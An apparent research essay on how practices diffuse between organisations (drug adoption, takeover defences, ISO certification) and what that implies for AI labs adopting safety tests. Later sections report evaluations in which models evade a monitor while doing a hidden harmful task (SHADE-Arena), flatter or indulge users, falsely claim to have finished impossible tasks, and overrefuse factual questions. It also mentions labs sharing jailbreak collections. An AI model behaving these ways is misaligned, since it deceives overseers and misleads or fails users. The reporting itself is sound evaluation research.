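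The term x_it covers the doctor's characteristics, the season and the two advertising stocks, and *a* is the strength of their effects. The sum is the doctor's exposure to earlier adopters, where y_j,t−1 is 1 if doctor j had adopted by the previous month and 0 otherwise, and w_ij is how much doctor j counts for doctor i. The function F turns the total into a probability. In this model, unlike in Burt's regression, a later adopter cannot influence an earlier one.

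The model covered 121 doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien ran it with their own measures of exposure and with Burt's, and obtained these values of b:

| Whose earlier adoption counts | Without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, new measure | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Contacts, Burt's measure | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Structural equivalents, new measure | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Structural equivalents, Burt's measure | 0.81 | 0.03 |

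When the model left out advertising, all four effects were statistically significant, though the first only at the 10% level. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure as for a doctor with none. When the model included advertising, none of the four effects was significant. Lederle's advertising was significant every time, and its competitors' never was. Lederle's coefficients imply that its advertising multiplied the odds of adoption roughly three- or fourfold at the campaign's height.

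This result has a weakness, because the advertising stock was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose over much the same period as adoption did. Controlling for anything else that rose over those months, such as favourable reports in the medical press, might also have removed the contagion effect. Two earlier reanalyses, Marsden and Podolny (1990) and Strang and Tuma (1993), had no advertising data but allowed for changes over time that affected all doctors, and they too found weak or no contagion. The finding common to all three analyses, as Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge, is that among doctors deciding in the same month, those with more adopters around them were not detectably more likely to adopt.

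That counts against the contact explanation, which had already failed in Burt's analysis, but its implications for rivalry are less clear. Burt found that structurally equivalent doctors adopted closer together in time than other doctors, and a campaign that reached every doctor equally would not, on its own, produce that pattern. Salesmen who called on doctors of similar standing at similar times could have produced it, but Van den Bulte and Lilien couldn't find records of how often salesmen visited.

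They also concede that their model would miss doctors who adopted because they expected a rival to, which is one way rivalry is supposed to work. So in the tetracycline data, doctors in the same position did adopt at similar times, but nobody has shown that one doctor's adoption caused another's.

### A riskier drug

Tetracycline may have been a poor drug for studying contagion, because prescribing it took little thought. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente studied a drug for a chronic viral infection that could damage internal organs and sometimes kill. Doctors couldn't quickly tell whether the drug was working, and specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Only 35% of the doctors who answered the survey adopted it within 17 months, compared with 87% for tetracycline over the same period.

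The study covered 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. Each could name up to eight colleagues they discussed the disease with and up to eight they referred patients to. The manufacturer supplied monthly records of its sales calls to each doctor, data that the tetracycline study lacked. The model also included a separate baseline for each month to account for any news or event that affected all the doctors at once.

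Iyengar and colleagues measured exposure in three ways. The number of a doctor's contacts who had adopted the drug had no detectable effect, and neither did the number who had prescribed it in the previous month. The number of prescriptions those contacts had written had an effect that was significant at the 5% level. Based on the rounded coefficient, ten more prescriptions a month by a doctor's contacts raised the odds of adoption by roughly 10%. The effect was clear only among doctors who didn't consider themselves especially influential.

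Iyengar and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors trust colleagues who have used a risky drug a lot. This result is probably the best evidence for the contact explanation in these studies, but it is modest. Only one of three measures showed an effect, and it only just passed the usual threshold, although the team had planned in advance to test whether heavy users had more influence. The team also tested only direct ties, so the results can't show whether rivalry would have predicted the dates better.

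AI evaluations are more like this drug than like tetracycline, because nobody can quickly check whether a test measures danger correctly. If the comparison holds, a lab that runs a test on every model may persuade its contacts more effectively than one that ran it once for a system card. A table of first adoptions would not show this difference between the two labs.

### Common causes and the reflection problem

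Marketing is an example of a common cause. Van den Bulte and Lilien recall an older example from Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. For AI labs, the common cause might be a new law or a widely reported incident.

A common cause can act gradually. If a product's price falls steadily and the prices people are willing to pay follow a bell curve, total adoption follows an S-curve even if no one influences anyone else. A test that becomes cheaper to run each year could spread through the labs in the same way. Giving each month its own baseline, as Iyengar and colleagues did, controls for causes that affect everyone equally, but not for a sales campaign aimed at particular doctors or a law that applies only to the largest labs.

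A different difficulty arises when researchers try to measure how far people follow the average of their group. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that this is generally impossible without strong assumptions, and sometimes even with them. It is known as the reflection problem. A simple equation for a lab's adoption month shows why:

y_i = a + bȳ + cx_i + dx̄

The lab's own month is y_i, and ȳ is the average month in its group. The lab's cost of running the test is x_i, and x̄ is the group's average cost. Influence is b, while d represents conditions that the whole group shares when costs are high, such as a shortage of qualified testers. Averaging the equation over the group gives

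ȳ = [a + (c + d)x̄] / (1 − b)

Suppose a researcher knows that c is 2 and sees that a group's average adoption month rises by 4 for each unit of average cost. The formula gives 4 both when labs follow one another (b = 0.5 and d = 0, so 2/0.5 = 4) and when they ignore one another (b = 0 and d = 2, so 4/1 = 4). If we adjust the constant a to match, the two versions also predict the same month for every individual lab, so more data of this kind could not distinguish them.

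Data on who is tied to whom offer a way around this problem, because researchers can then study the influence of particular people instead of a group average. It helps if most ties run in one direction, so that a doctor doesn't directly influence the same people who influence them. In the study by Iyengar and colleagues, only three of the 234 ties among the doctors surveyed were mutual. But people don't form ties at random, which creates another problem.

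### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change both students' weight. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries might think one friend's weight had influenced the other's.

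*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with the question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or a shared taste for thrills may explain both why they jump and why they became friends, through a love of roller coasters. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. The distinction matters in practice because holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example influences him. Likewise, persuading one AI lab to adopt a test will lead others to adopt it only if labs influence one another.

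Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data can't, in general, separate influence from homophily when the trait behind the homophily is hidden. For example, suppose that founders who worry about biological weapons tend to make friends with each other, and that their labs tend to adopt biosecurity tests. A researcher studying two labs, A and B, can see whether their founders are friends and whether each lab has adopted the tests, but not whether the founders worry.

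If A adopted a test last year, its founders probably worry. If A's founders are friends with B's, then B's probably worry too, which makes B likely to adopt the test this year. A's adoption therefore predicts B's, even if nobody at B has heard of A's test. In symbols, with X for the hidden worry and Y for adoption, the connection runs

Y_A(last year) ← X_A → friendship ← X_B → Y_B(this year)

Each arrow runs from cause to effect, and no arrow runs from A's adoption to B's. The two worries become correlated because the researcher is looking at a pair of friends. A larger sample doesn't help, because the data can be exactly the same with or without influence. Adding the labs' earlier behaviour, their visible characteristics or a third lab doesn't help either, and neither does assuming that all the effects are linear.

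The proof shows that anyone who claims to have measured influence from such data is relying on an assumption about hidden traits. It doesn't show that influence is absent or rare. The proof concerns influence along ties, but structural equivalence has the same weakness, because a lab's position consists of its ties to third parties. If worried founders choose the same investors and outside testers, their labs will be structurally equivalent and will adopt the same tests without any rivalry. Burt's coefficient fell by a quarter when he allowed for five characteristics of the doctors, and nobody knows how much further it would fall if he could also allow for the characteristics he couldn't measure.

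Researchers can also mistake the spread of a choice through ties for the effect of a trait. Shalizi and Thomas showed by simulation that if similar people form ties and a choice spreads along those ties, a trait can predict the choice well without affecting it. For example, a researcher might find that labs with worried founders run more biosecurity tests and conclude that the worry led to the tests, when the tests had spread among friends.

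### Designs that help

The most direct remedy is to measure the hidden traits. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it is enough to observe either the traits that influence who forms ties with whom or the traits that influence who adopts. For AI labs, the traits that influence ties may be easier to observe, since people can sometimes say why two companies began working together.

Even one complete set of traits is hard to collect. Aral and colleagues (2009), whose work Shalizi and Thomas discuss, studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. They matched users on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted the service with those whose contacts hadn't. Similarity on any other characteristic could still be mistaken for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* concludes that researchers generally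 can't control for all homophily unless they have a great deal of control over the data collection.

One popular shortcut uses friendships that only one side acknowledges. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait ought to work equally in both directions. Christakis and Fowler relied on this reasoning when they argued in 2007 that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found the lopsided pattern. It can appear when people named as friends differ systematically in some hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait affects behaviour differently at different levels. Small labs that watch famous ones might well meet both conditions.

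Using a comparison case is more promising. To test whether one person influenced another, Elwert and Christakis (2008) looked for a third person who was similar to the second in the same way as the first, but who couldn't have influenced them. Any apparent influence from the third person measures homophily, and any additional influence from the first is presumably real. For a lab, the third party might be a former partner with which it cut all contact before a test existed. If the lab's adoption of the test follows its current partner's much more closely than its former partner's, contact becomes a more believable explanation.

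An experiment would keep hidden traits from biasing the result. Researchers would give a new test to a few labs chosen at random, then watch whether the labs' contacts or their rivals adopted it next. The test would have to stay unpublished, because publication would reveal it to contacts and rivals at the same time. The labs would also have to be free to tell customers they were using it, since otherwise their rivals would have nothing to respond to.

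## How have practices spread between companies in other industries?

A doctor can decide alone whether to prescribe a drug, but a company may need its directors, executives and specialist staff to agree before it adopts a new practice. Each of these groups knows different people outside the company, so researchers studying how companies influence each other have to decide whose contacts to count.

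### Two takeover defences

In the 1980s, many large American companies feared hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its management's wishes. One response was the poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy extra shares at a discount once a hostile buyer's holding passes a set limit. The new shares dilute the buyer's stake and make the takeover far more expensive. Another response was the golden parachute, a contract that promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

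*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compared how poison pills and golden parachutes spread between companies. Poison pills spread quickly, through directors who sat on the boards of several companies, while golden parachutes spread slowly, among companies located near one another.

Davis and Greve argue that a company's networks expose it to particular role models and to particular standards of what is appropriate. This may explain why pills and parachutes spread differently. The board decides whether to adopt a pill, and a director who had already approved one elsewhere could tell the others what the lawyers had advised and how shareholders had reacted. Parachutes risked looking greedy because the executives themselves stood to gain, and executives might well have judged that risk by what respectable companies nearby were doing. *Corporations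 favor elite nonprofits*, a University of Michigan press release about a study of corporate giving, reports that executives are more inclined to follow local standards when they expect to see their colleagues every month at the club or a board meeting.

But distance is a poor measure of contact, because neighbouring companies may also compete for the same executives. If one offers golden parachutes, the others may have to do the same to keep their managers, even if the companies never discuss the subject. The result for parachutes is therefore compatible with both contact and competition for executives.

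The evidence that contact spread the pill is stronger, because an earlier study compared the two explanations directly. In *Agents without Principles?*, Davis (1991) followed a panel of Fortune 500 companies from July 1984 to August 1989. He attributed the pill's rapid spread partly to each company's ownership and other characteristics, and partly to directors shared with other companies. The pattern fitted cohesion (spread through direct contact) better than structural equivalence (imitation of companies in similar positions).

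The main weakness is the same problem of homophily, since boards choose their directors as people choose their friends. A board that wants to protect its managers from a takeover may recruit like-minded people, some of whom will have approved pills elsewhere. The company would then adopt a pill soon after the others that share its directors, even if the new directors persuaded nobody.

Shared directors have also lost their importance. Chu and Davis (2016) found that having several such ties to earlier adopters no longer explained how practices spread among American companies. They concluded that if new practices still spread fast and widely, it happens in some other way. The ties that mattered in the 1980s are therefore not a reliable guide to which ties matter between AI labs.

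Practices may also change as they spread. *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded* examined the contents of golden parachute contracts, on the theory that companies modify a contested practice when they adopt it, so its versions differ in how much they cover and how similar they are to each other. A list of companies with parachutes would not show these differences, just as a list of labs with safety frameworks does not show the gaps that METR found at Cohere and xAI.

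### Judging charities

A company's giving officer decides which charities deserve its money. As with choosing tests for an AI model, it is hard to tell from the results whether the choice was a good one. In *Interorganization Contagion in Corporate Philanthropy*, Galaskiewicz and Burt (1991) studied whether giving officers in the Minneapolis–St Paul area formed opinions of local charities that followed those of the colleagues they dealt with or those of officers who held the same position in the network.

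Position predicted opinions better than contact did, according to the summary in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002), which matches what Burt had found for doctors and tetracycline. An officer might keep up with a counterpart at another company without ever speaking to them. If the counterpart supports a charity that everyone comes to admire, the officer who overlooked it will look badly informed to the local charities and business leaders they both deal with.

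Of the company studies discussed here, this one is the most like labs judging tests, but it measured opinions rather than adoption. A lab might share its rivals' high opinion of a test and still not run it, because running a new test takes staff and computing power. Two officers who agree may also have reached the same view independently because they do the same job for similar companies. And the study isn't entirely independent support for the tetracycline result, since Burt worked on both.

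Officers in the same position also hear the same gossip about each charity, so they may have been following their contacts indirectly. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi, whose work Guler and colleagues discuss, treated such shared influences as an alternative explanation to rivalry.

Later research on corporate giving suggests that the effects of position and contact are often hard to separate. *Institutional Equivalence* (2016) argues that companies in the same industry and the same local community are an especially clear reference group for one another, so they should imitate each other most closely. But these companies are also the most likely both to compete and to meet. If AI labs behave in the same way, imitation will be strongest among labs in the same business and the same city, where the effects of contact and rivalry are hardest to tell apart.

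### Quality certificates

ISO 9000 is a set of standards for how a company manages quality, sponsored by the International Organization for Standardization. Companies write down their procedures, such as those for purchasing and inspection, and an outside auditor called a registrar checks both the documents and whether the company follows them. The registrar doesn't assess the products, so a company could hold a certificate and still sell poor goods. Similarly, a safety framework describes how a lab tests its models but doesn't show that they are safe.

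Certification took between nine months and more than two years, and in 1996 it cost a company about $187,000 on average. Earlier findings conflicted on whether it improved quality or sales. Even so, the number of certificates worldwide rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998, while Britain's share fell from 60% to 22%. Guler and colleagues suspected that efficiency alone could not explain the spread.

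They studied 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, with 468 yearly observations in all, and predicted the number of certificates in each country from conditions the year before. Their measure of contact was trade:

C_i = Σ_j N_j (T_ij / T_i)²

N_j is the number of certificates in country j in the previous year, T_ij is the trade between countries i and j, and T_i is country i's total trade. Squaring the trade shares gives extra weight to a country's main trading partners, much as a high v gives extra weight to the closest lab in Burt's model. Suppose a country has two partners, one with 1,000 certificates and one with 200. If it trades equally with both, its exposure is 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 200 = 300. If 80% of its trade is with the first partner, its exposure rises to 0.64 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 200 = 648.

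For competition, they used

R_i = Σ_j N_j r_ij

where r_ij is the correlation between the two countries' mixes of exports and imports across 34 product categories. A country with 1,000 certificates and a correlation of 0.8 adds 800 to the total.

Guler and colleagues call this similarity "role equivalence." It requires two countries to trade in the same goods, even if their partners differ, whereas structural equivalence requires them to trade with the same partners. Labs with similar chatbots but entirely different customers would therefore be role equivalent.

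They chose this measure because structural equivalence, when they calculated it, had a correlation of 0.75 with their measure of contact, and replacing one with the other gave much the same results. They concluded that structural equivalence measured indirect contact through shared trading partners rather than competition, an interpretation Burt had rejected for doctors. We therefore can't use the ISO data to distinguish contact from structural equivalence as Burt defined it, only from a different kind of similarity.

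These results come from the full model, which uses logarithms. Doubling an influence therefore multiplies the expected number of certificates by 2 raised to the power of its coefficient.

| Influence, measured the year before | Coefficient | Change in certificates if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates among trading partners | 0.722 | +65% |
| Government spending relative to the economy | 0.463 | +38% |
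| Foreign companies' investment relative to the economy | 0.369 | +29% |
| Certificates among countries trading in the same goods | 0.146 | +11% |
| Technical articles per person | 0.017 | +1% (not significant) |

Government spending rarely doubles relative to the economy, so the table exaggerates its practical importance. The two measures of other countries' certificates are easier to compare because both varied widely. The effect of trading partners was much larger than that of competitors. It was also more robust, since it remained significant when Guler and colleagues used ordinary regression instead, while the effect of competitors did not. They thought this was because ordinary regression is unsuitable for such data.

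The spread of certification through trade doesn't show that companies discussed it with each other, because a customer can insist that its suppliers get certified. In a 1991 survey that Guler and colleagues cite, more than half of the large firms in five European countries required certified supplies. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, and its results fit the idea that certification spread from customers to their suppliers. A company that exports to a country may thus adopt that country's management practices. It may have done so mainly to meet customers' demands, which DiMaggio and Powell would call coercive pressure, with little discussion of whether the standards were any good. Guler and colleagues accept that their measure mixes such pressure with shared norms and the exchange of information.

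The timing is also open to doubt, because both measures add up other countries' certificates, which were increasing almost everywhere. The model allowed for steady annual growth but had no separate baseline for each year, so a worldwide surge in one year could have looked like the influence of trading partners or competitors. The estimated steady growth was about 59% a year with only the control variables, such as population and income, but fell to about 7% in the full model. Guler and colleagues took this drop to mean that certification had grown through trade networks. But the same drop would occur if their measures merely rose along with the world total, as the number of earlier adopters rose along with Lederle's advertising in the tetracycline data.

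The data also begin six years after the first certificates, so they mostly describe late adoption. Studies of civil service reform and quality management suggest that late adopters often adopt for different reasons than early ones. The data count certificates, not changes in how companies worked, and Guler and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have got certified for show and changed little, which sociologists call decoupling.

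### Copying without ties

Companies can also imitate others without knowing or competing with them. In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) studied which investment banks companies hired to advise on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A company might choose a bank because many others had used it (frequency imitation), because companies with particular features, such as general success, had used it (trait imitation), or because it seemed to have worked well for others (outcome imitation).

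The measure of outcomes was the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. A low premium is good for the buyer, so a bank whose earlier clients paid low premiums should attract more business.

Haunschild and Miner found all three kinds of imitation, each independent of the others. But companies learned from premiums only when the results were extremely clear. They still sometimes hired banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997). When it was hard to value the target or judge the bank's skill, companies paid more attention to how many others had used the bank and less to the premiums its clients had paid.

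This result is worrying for AI tests because companies can compare acquisition premiums, but no similar figure shows whether a biosecurity test was useful. If no attack happens, the test may have helped or there may have been no danger. Labs that behave like these companies will tend to run the tests that are already common or that prominent labs run, even if better tests exist.

Haunschild and Miner's study, however, can't settle whether practices spread through contact or structural equivalence, because it tested neither. A company that hired a popular bank might have read about it in the newspapers or heard about it from a friend. The bank might also have become popular for reasons other than imitation, such as being good or having more people out looking for business, as Lederle did with its salesmen.

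Research on more recent acquisitions has the same difficulty. Ozmel, Reuer and Wu (2017), in *Interorganizational Imitation and Acquisitions of High-tech Ventures*, found that a technology start-up was more likely to be bought when the number of acquisitions in its subfield had risen, or when the companies making them had become more prominent. They interpreted this as frequency and trait imitation. But a technology that suddenly looked promising would attract more buyers, including more prominent ones, even if none of them copied the others.

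### What decides the route

These studies disagree. Contact predicted the spread of the poison pill better than structural equivalence did, but structural equivalence was the better predictor of opinions of charities. In the ISO data, trading partners mattered more than competitors. However, the competitors were countries that traded in the same goods, which is not how the Minneapolis–St Paul researchers defined position.

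These studies may all be right if different practices spread in different ways. Four conditions seem likely to matter: how visible a practice is, how much unwritten know-how it requires, how contested it is, and who is watching. None of the studies varied one condition while holding the others constant, so the predictions that follow are hypotheses, and evidence from AI labs could count against any of them.

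**Visibility.** A company can't imitate a practice without direct contact unless it can see the practice. Companies advertise their ISO certificates, so competitors know who has one. Poison pills also had to be public to deter takeovers, but they spread through shared directors. Outsiders could see that a company had a pill, but perhaps not how its board had decided to adopt it or defended it to shareholders.

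If a practice's visibility determines whether it spreads by imitation or direct contact, we should expect labs with no ties to a test's originator to adopt a published test about as soon as well-connected labs do, but an unpublished test much later or not at all. If well-connected labs consistently adopt even published tests earlier, they are probably getting more from their contacts than news that the tests exist.

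That extra benefit may be tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down. Discussing knowledge that is hard to move, Monge and Contractor describe two kinds of alliance. In a product link, a company relies on an ally to make something for it. In a knowledge link, the partners learn from each other or develop new skills together. A lab that pays an outside evaluator for a finished report has something like a product link, while a lab whose staff design the test with the evaluator has a knowledge link.

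Tacit knowledge like this should spread mainly when people work together or change jobs, so a lab that only buys reports should keep needing the evaluator. If these labs soon run equally good versions of the test themselves, tacit knowledge matters less than this argument assumes.

The ISO study offers little support for the idea that expertise matters. In the main model, countries that published more technical articles on engineering and quality did not gain significantly more certificates, though they did under two other estimation methods. But a company might get certified without much expertise, and an article count is a poor measure of know-how that people can't put into articles.

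**Controversy.** When adopting a practice might draw criticism, a company may first want to know that people it respects will accept it. That would explain why golden parachutes spread slowly and locally, but not why poison pills, which also protected managers from takeovers, spread quickly. Perhaps controversy affects whose approval a company seeks. A board could get reassurance about a pill from its own directors, whereas executives who wanted parachutes had to worry about how the wider business community would see them.

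For AI labs, the most contested practices are likely to be those that could cost a lot of money, such as a promise to stop developing a model if it proves too dangerous. Such promises will probably start among labs whose leaders know one another, and they will probably spread more slowly and vary more in wording between labs than ordinary coding benchmarks do. If several labs with few ties published almost the same promise within weeks of each other, that would count against this prediction, unless a government had asked them all for it.

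Companies adopt some practices because of who will notice. ISO certificates mattered to customers, who could take their business elsewhere, so certification could spread among suppliers that had never spoken to one another. A corporate giving officer's reputation may depend more on people who know the local charities than on customers.

An AI test whose results are meant for customers will probably spread to the labs that sell to those customers, even labs with no contacts at other labs. If only specialists can tell whether a lab has run a test properly, the test will probably spread among labs whose specialists know one another.

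A clearer test would be a change of audience, such as a large buyer starting to ask labs for the results of a particular evaluation. Labs that sell to that buyer should soon adopt the evaluation, while labs that sell to other customers should not, even if their staff have friends at the labs that do. This would be a sign of rivalry only if one lab had already used the evaluation to win the buyer's business. Otherwise, the labs would be responding to the same request, not to each other.

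Uncertainty could lead labs to copy what is popular or to follow their own contacts. Companies that were unsure about an acquisition relied more on what was popular, whereas the doctors that Iyengar and colleagues studied seemed to follow contacts who prescribed the riskier drug heavily. If labs behave like the companies, the number of labs already running a test should predict who adopts it next, but their own contacts should matter more if they behave like the doctors.

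## Which AI labs are in contact, and which are alike?

To find out whether AI labs follow their contacts or the labs most like them, we first need to know which labs are in contact and which are alike. Nobody has asked lab employees whom they turn to for advice, as the tetracycline researchers asked doctors, so we have to infer the labs' ties from membership lists, job changes, joint papers and the names of outside testers. These sources leave out most private friendships, which may matter most.

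### Where the labs meet

The Frontier Model Forum gives several leading labs a formal channel for contact. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the industry-funded nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). They don't include xAI or any Chinese lab.

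In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern (including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things.

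A collection of jailbreaks is almost a test, since a lab can run it on its own model and count the failures. Rival labs could therefore plausibly share unpublished tests through the Forum. But the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Outsiders know that the members share information, but not which lab gave what to whom, or when.

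The Frontier Model Forum also publishes some of its work, including public briefs in early 2025 on thresholds in safety frameworks and on how to report biological evaluations. If labs outside the Forum follow such briefs as quickly as members do, membership probably does little to spread these practices.

Some of the sharing is directed against labs outside the group. *Frontier Model Forum*, a consultant's article relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share methods of detecting distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs) by Chinese labs. The article is a weak source, but if it is right, the Forum both connects the American labs and helps them limit what Chinese labs can learn from their models.

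Newer groups have overlapping members. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises a report on the plan in The Information, a technology news site. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Meta was not expected to be assessed in the first round.

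Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points to the accord's promise that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Representatives of all six met government officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

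OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are thus involved in the Forum, the planned standards body and the accord. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, while xAI only signed the accord. The Paris call, a declaration, has different signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among them, but reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Signing the same document is weak evidence of contact, because two companies can each agree a text with a government without ever speaking to each other.

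### People and papers

Job changes are better evidence of contact, because they have dates and people take unwritten knowledge with them. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024.

People also move between labs and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to 李, both were under discussion as scientific advisers to the planned standards body, though its organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list.

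Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. They are concerned about the auditors' independence, but a waiting period would also slow the spread of methods.

Former colleagues at different labs may run similar tests only because of their shared training. But that alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both run dangerous-capability evaluations, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before most of today's versions existed.

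Researchers at rival labs sometimes write papers together. In July 2025, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Such a paper shows that some people at the two companies were in contact about a particular subject at a particular time. It is weaker evidence of contact when the author list is very long, because two people can contribute to different parts without talking to each other.

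Evaluators also write papers together. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, including three from METR, two from Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, and one from Transluce, another evaluator. Evaluators have their own association too, the AI Evaluator Forum. A method could therefore pass from one lab's evaluator to another's and reach a lab that has no direct contact with the lab where the method started.

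### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the best-documented contact between two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. Both used the same interfaces as outside developers, and each relaxed some external safety filters so that the other could complete its tests.

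Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of test. In the largest, a version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, trying to draw out bad behaviour, and another copy of Claude scored the results, about 1,250 conversations in all.

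GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, often with little pretext from the user. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Some models, especially GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, went along with users who seemed delusional.

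Anthropic also used the SHADE-Arena benchmark, in which a model has to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at the hidden task much more often than OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its testing software, whose handling of tools may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

OpenAI ran four groups of tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). One group measured whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The Claude models did well on these, and slightly better than o3 when the two sets of instructions conflicted. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made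 more things up.

The last group of tests covered scheming, in which a model covertly does something its developers wouldn't want. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' models differed very little overall.

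Neither company treated the numbers as a precise ranking, because each had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's software caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI's testers had found some of their trickiest prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, so it isn't surprising that Claude resisted them well. The tests were easy to run on a rival's models, but the skill of getting a fair result from an unfamiliar model was harder to acquire. In Monge and Contractor's terms, the tests were migratory knowledge and the skill was embedded knowledge.

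It is hard to show that either lab changed anything because of the exercise. Bowman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic tested afterwards, was much better on misuse than Opus 4 and somewhat better on sycophancy, but they don't claim that the exercise caused these improvements. They also mention recent changes to the instructions that Claude receives in every conversation. They say that they learned about limitations in their own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped them improve their testing tools.

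OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which came out in early August. It also released its first public sycophancy evaluations with that model, weeks after Anthropic had tested OpenAI's older models for sycophancy. The timing fits the contact explanation. However, OpenAI says it was already working on sycophancy, and in April 2025 it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. That withdrawal could explain the new evaluations without any help from Anthropic.

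Later adoptions would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing (whether a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative) were new to OpenAI's programme. If OpenAI began testing for it now, the exercise would be an obvious explanation, but OpenAI, like any other lab, could also have read about the behaviour and the automated auditor in the system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic had already published.

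Anthropic expected publication to matter more than this kind of contact. Bowman and colleagues wrote that close coordination would remain a small part of the company's safety testing because it takes so much work, and that releasing test materials openly could reach more developers. If they are right, even two labs that have tested each other's models will learn about each other's methods mostly from what they publish.

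OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a second round of tests on each other's models. They tried to arrange one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026. Lawyers for both companies had worked on a binding agreement earlier that year, the Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, and neither company could have kept the other's data.

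Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. A source relayed by SBS didn't know whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal, but he relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. He suggests that labs might hesitate because a rival could use its access to distil the model, and because a lab that released a model after a rival's written warning might face heavy liability.

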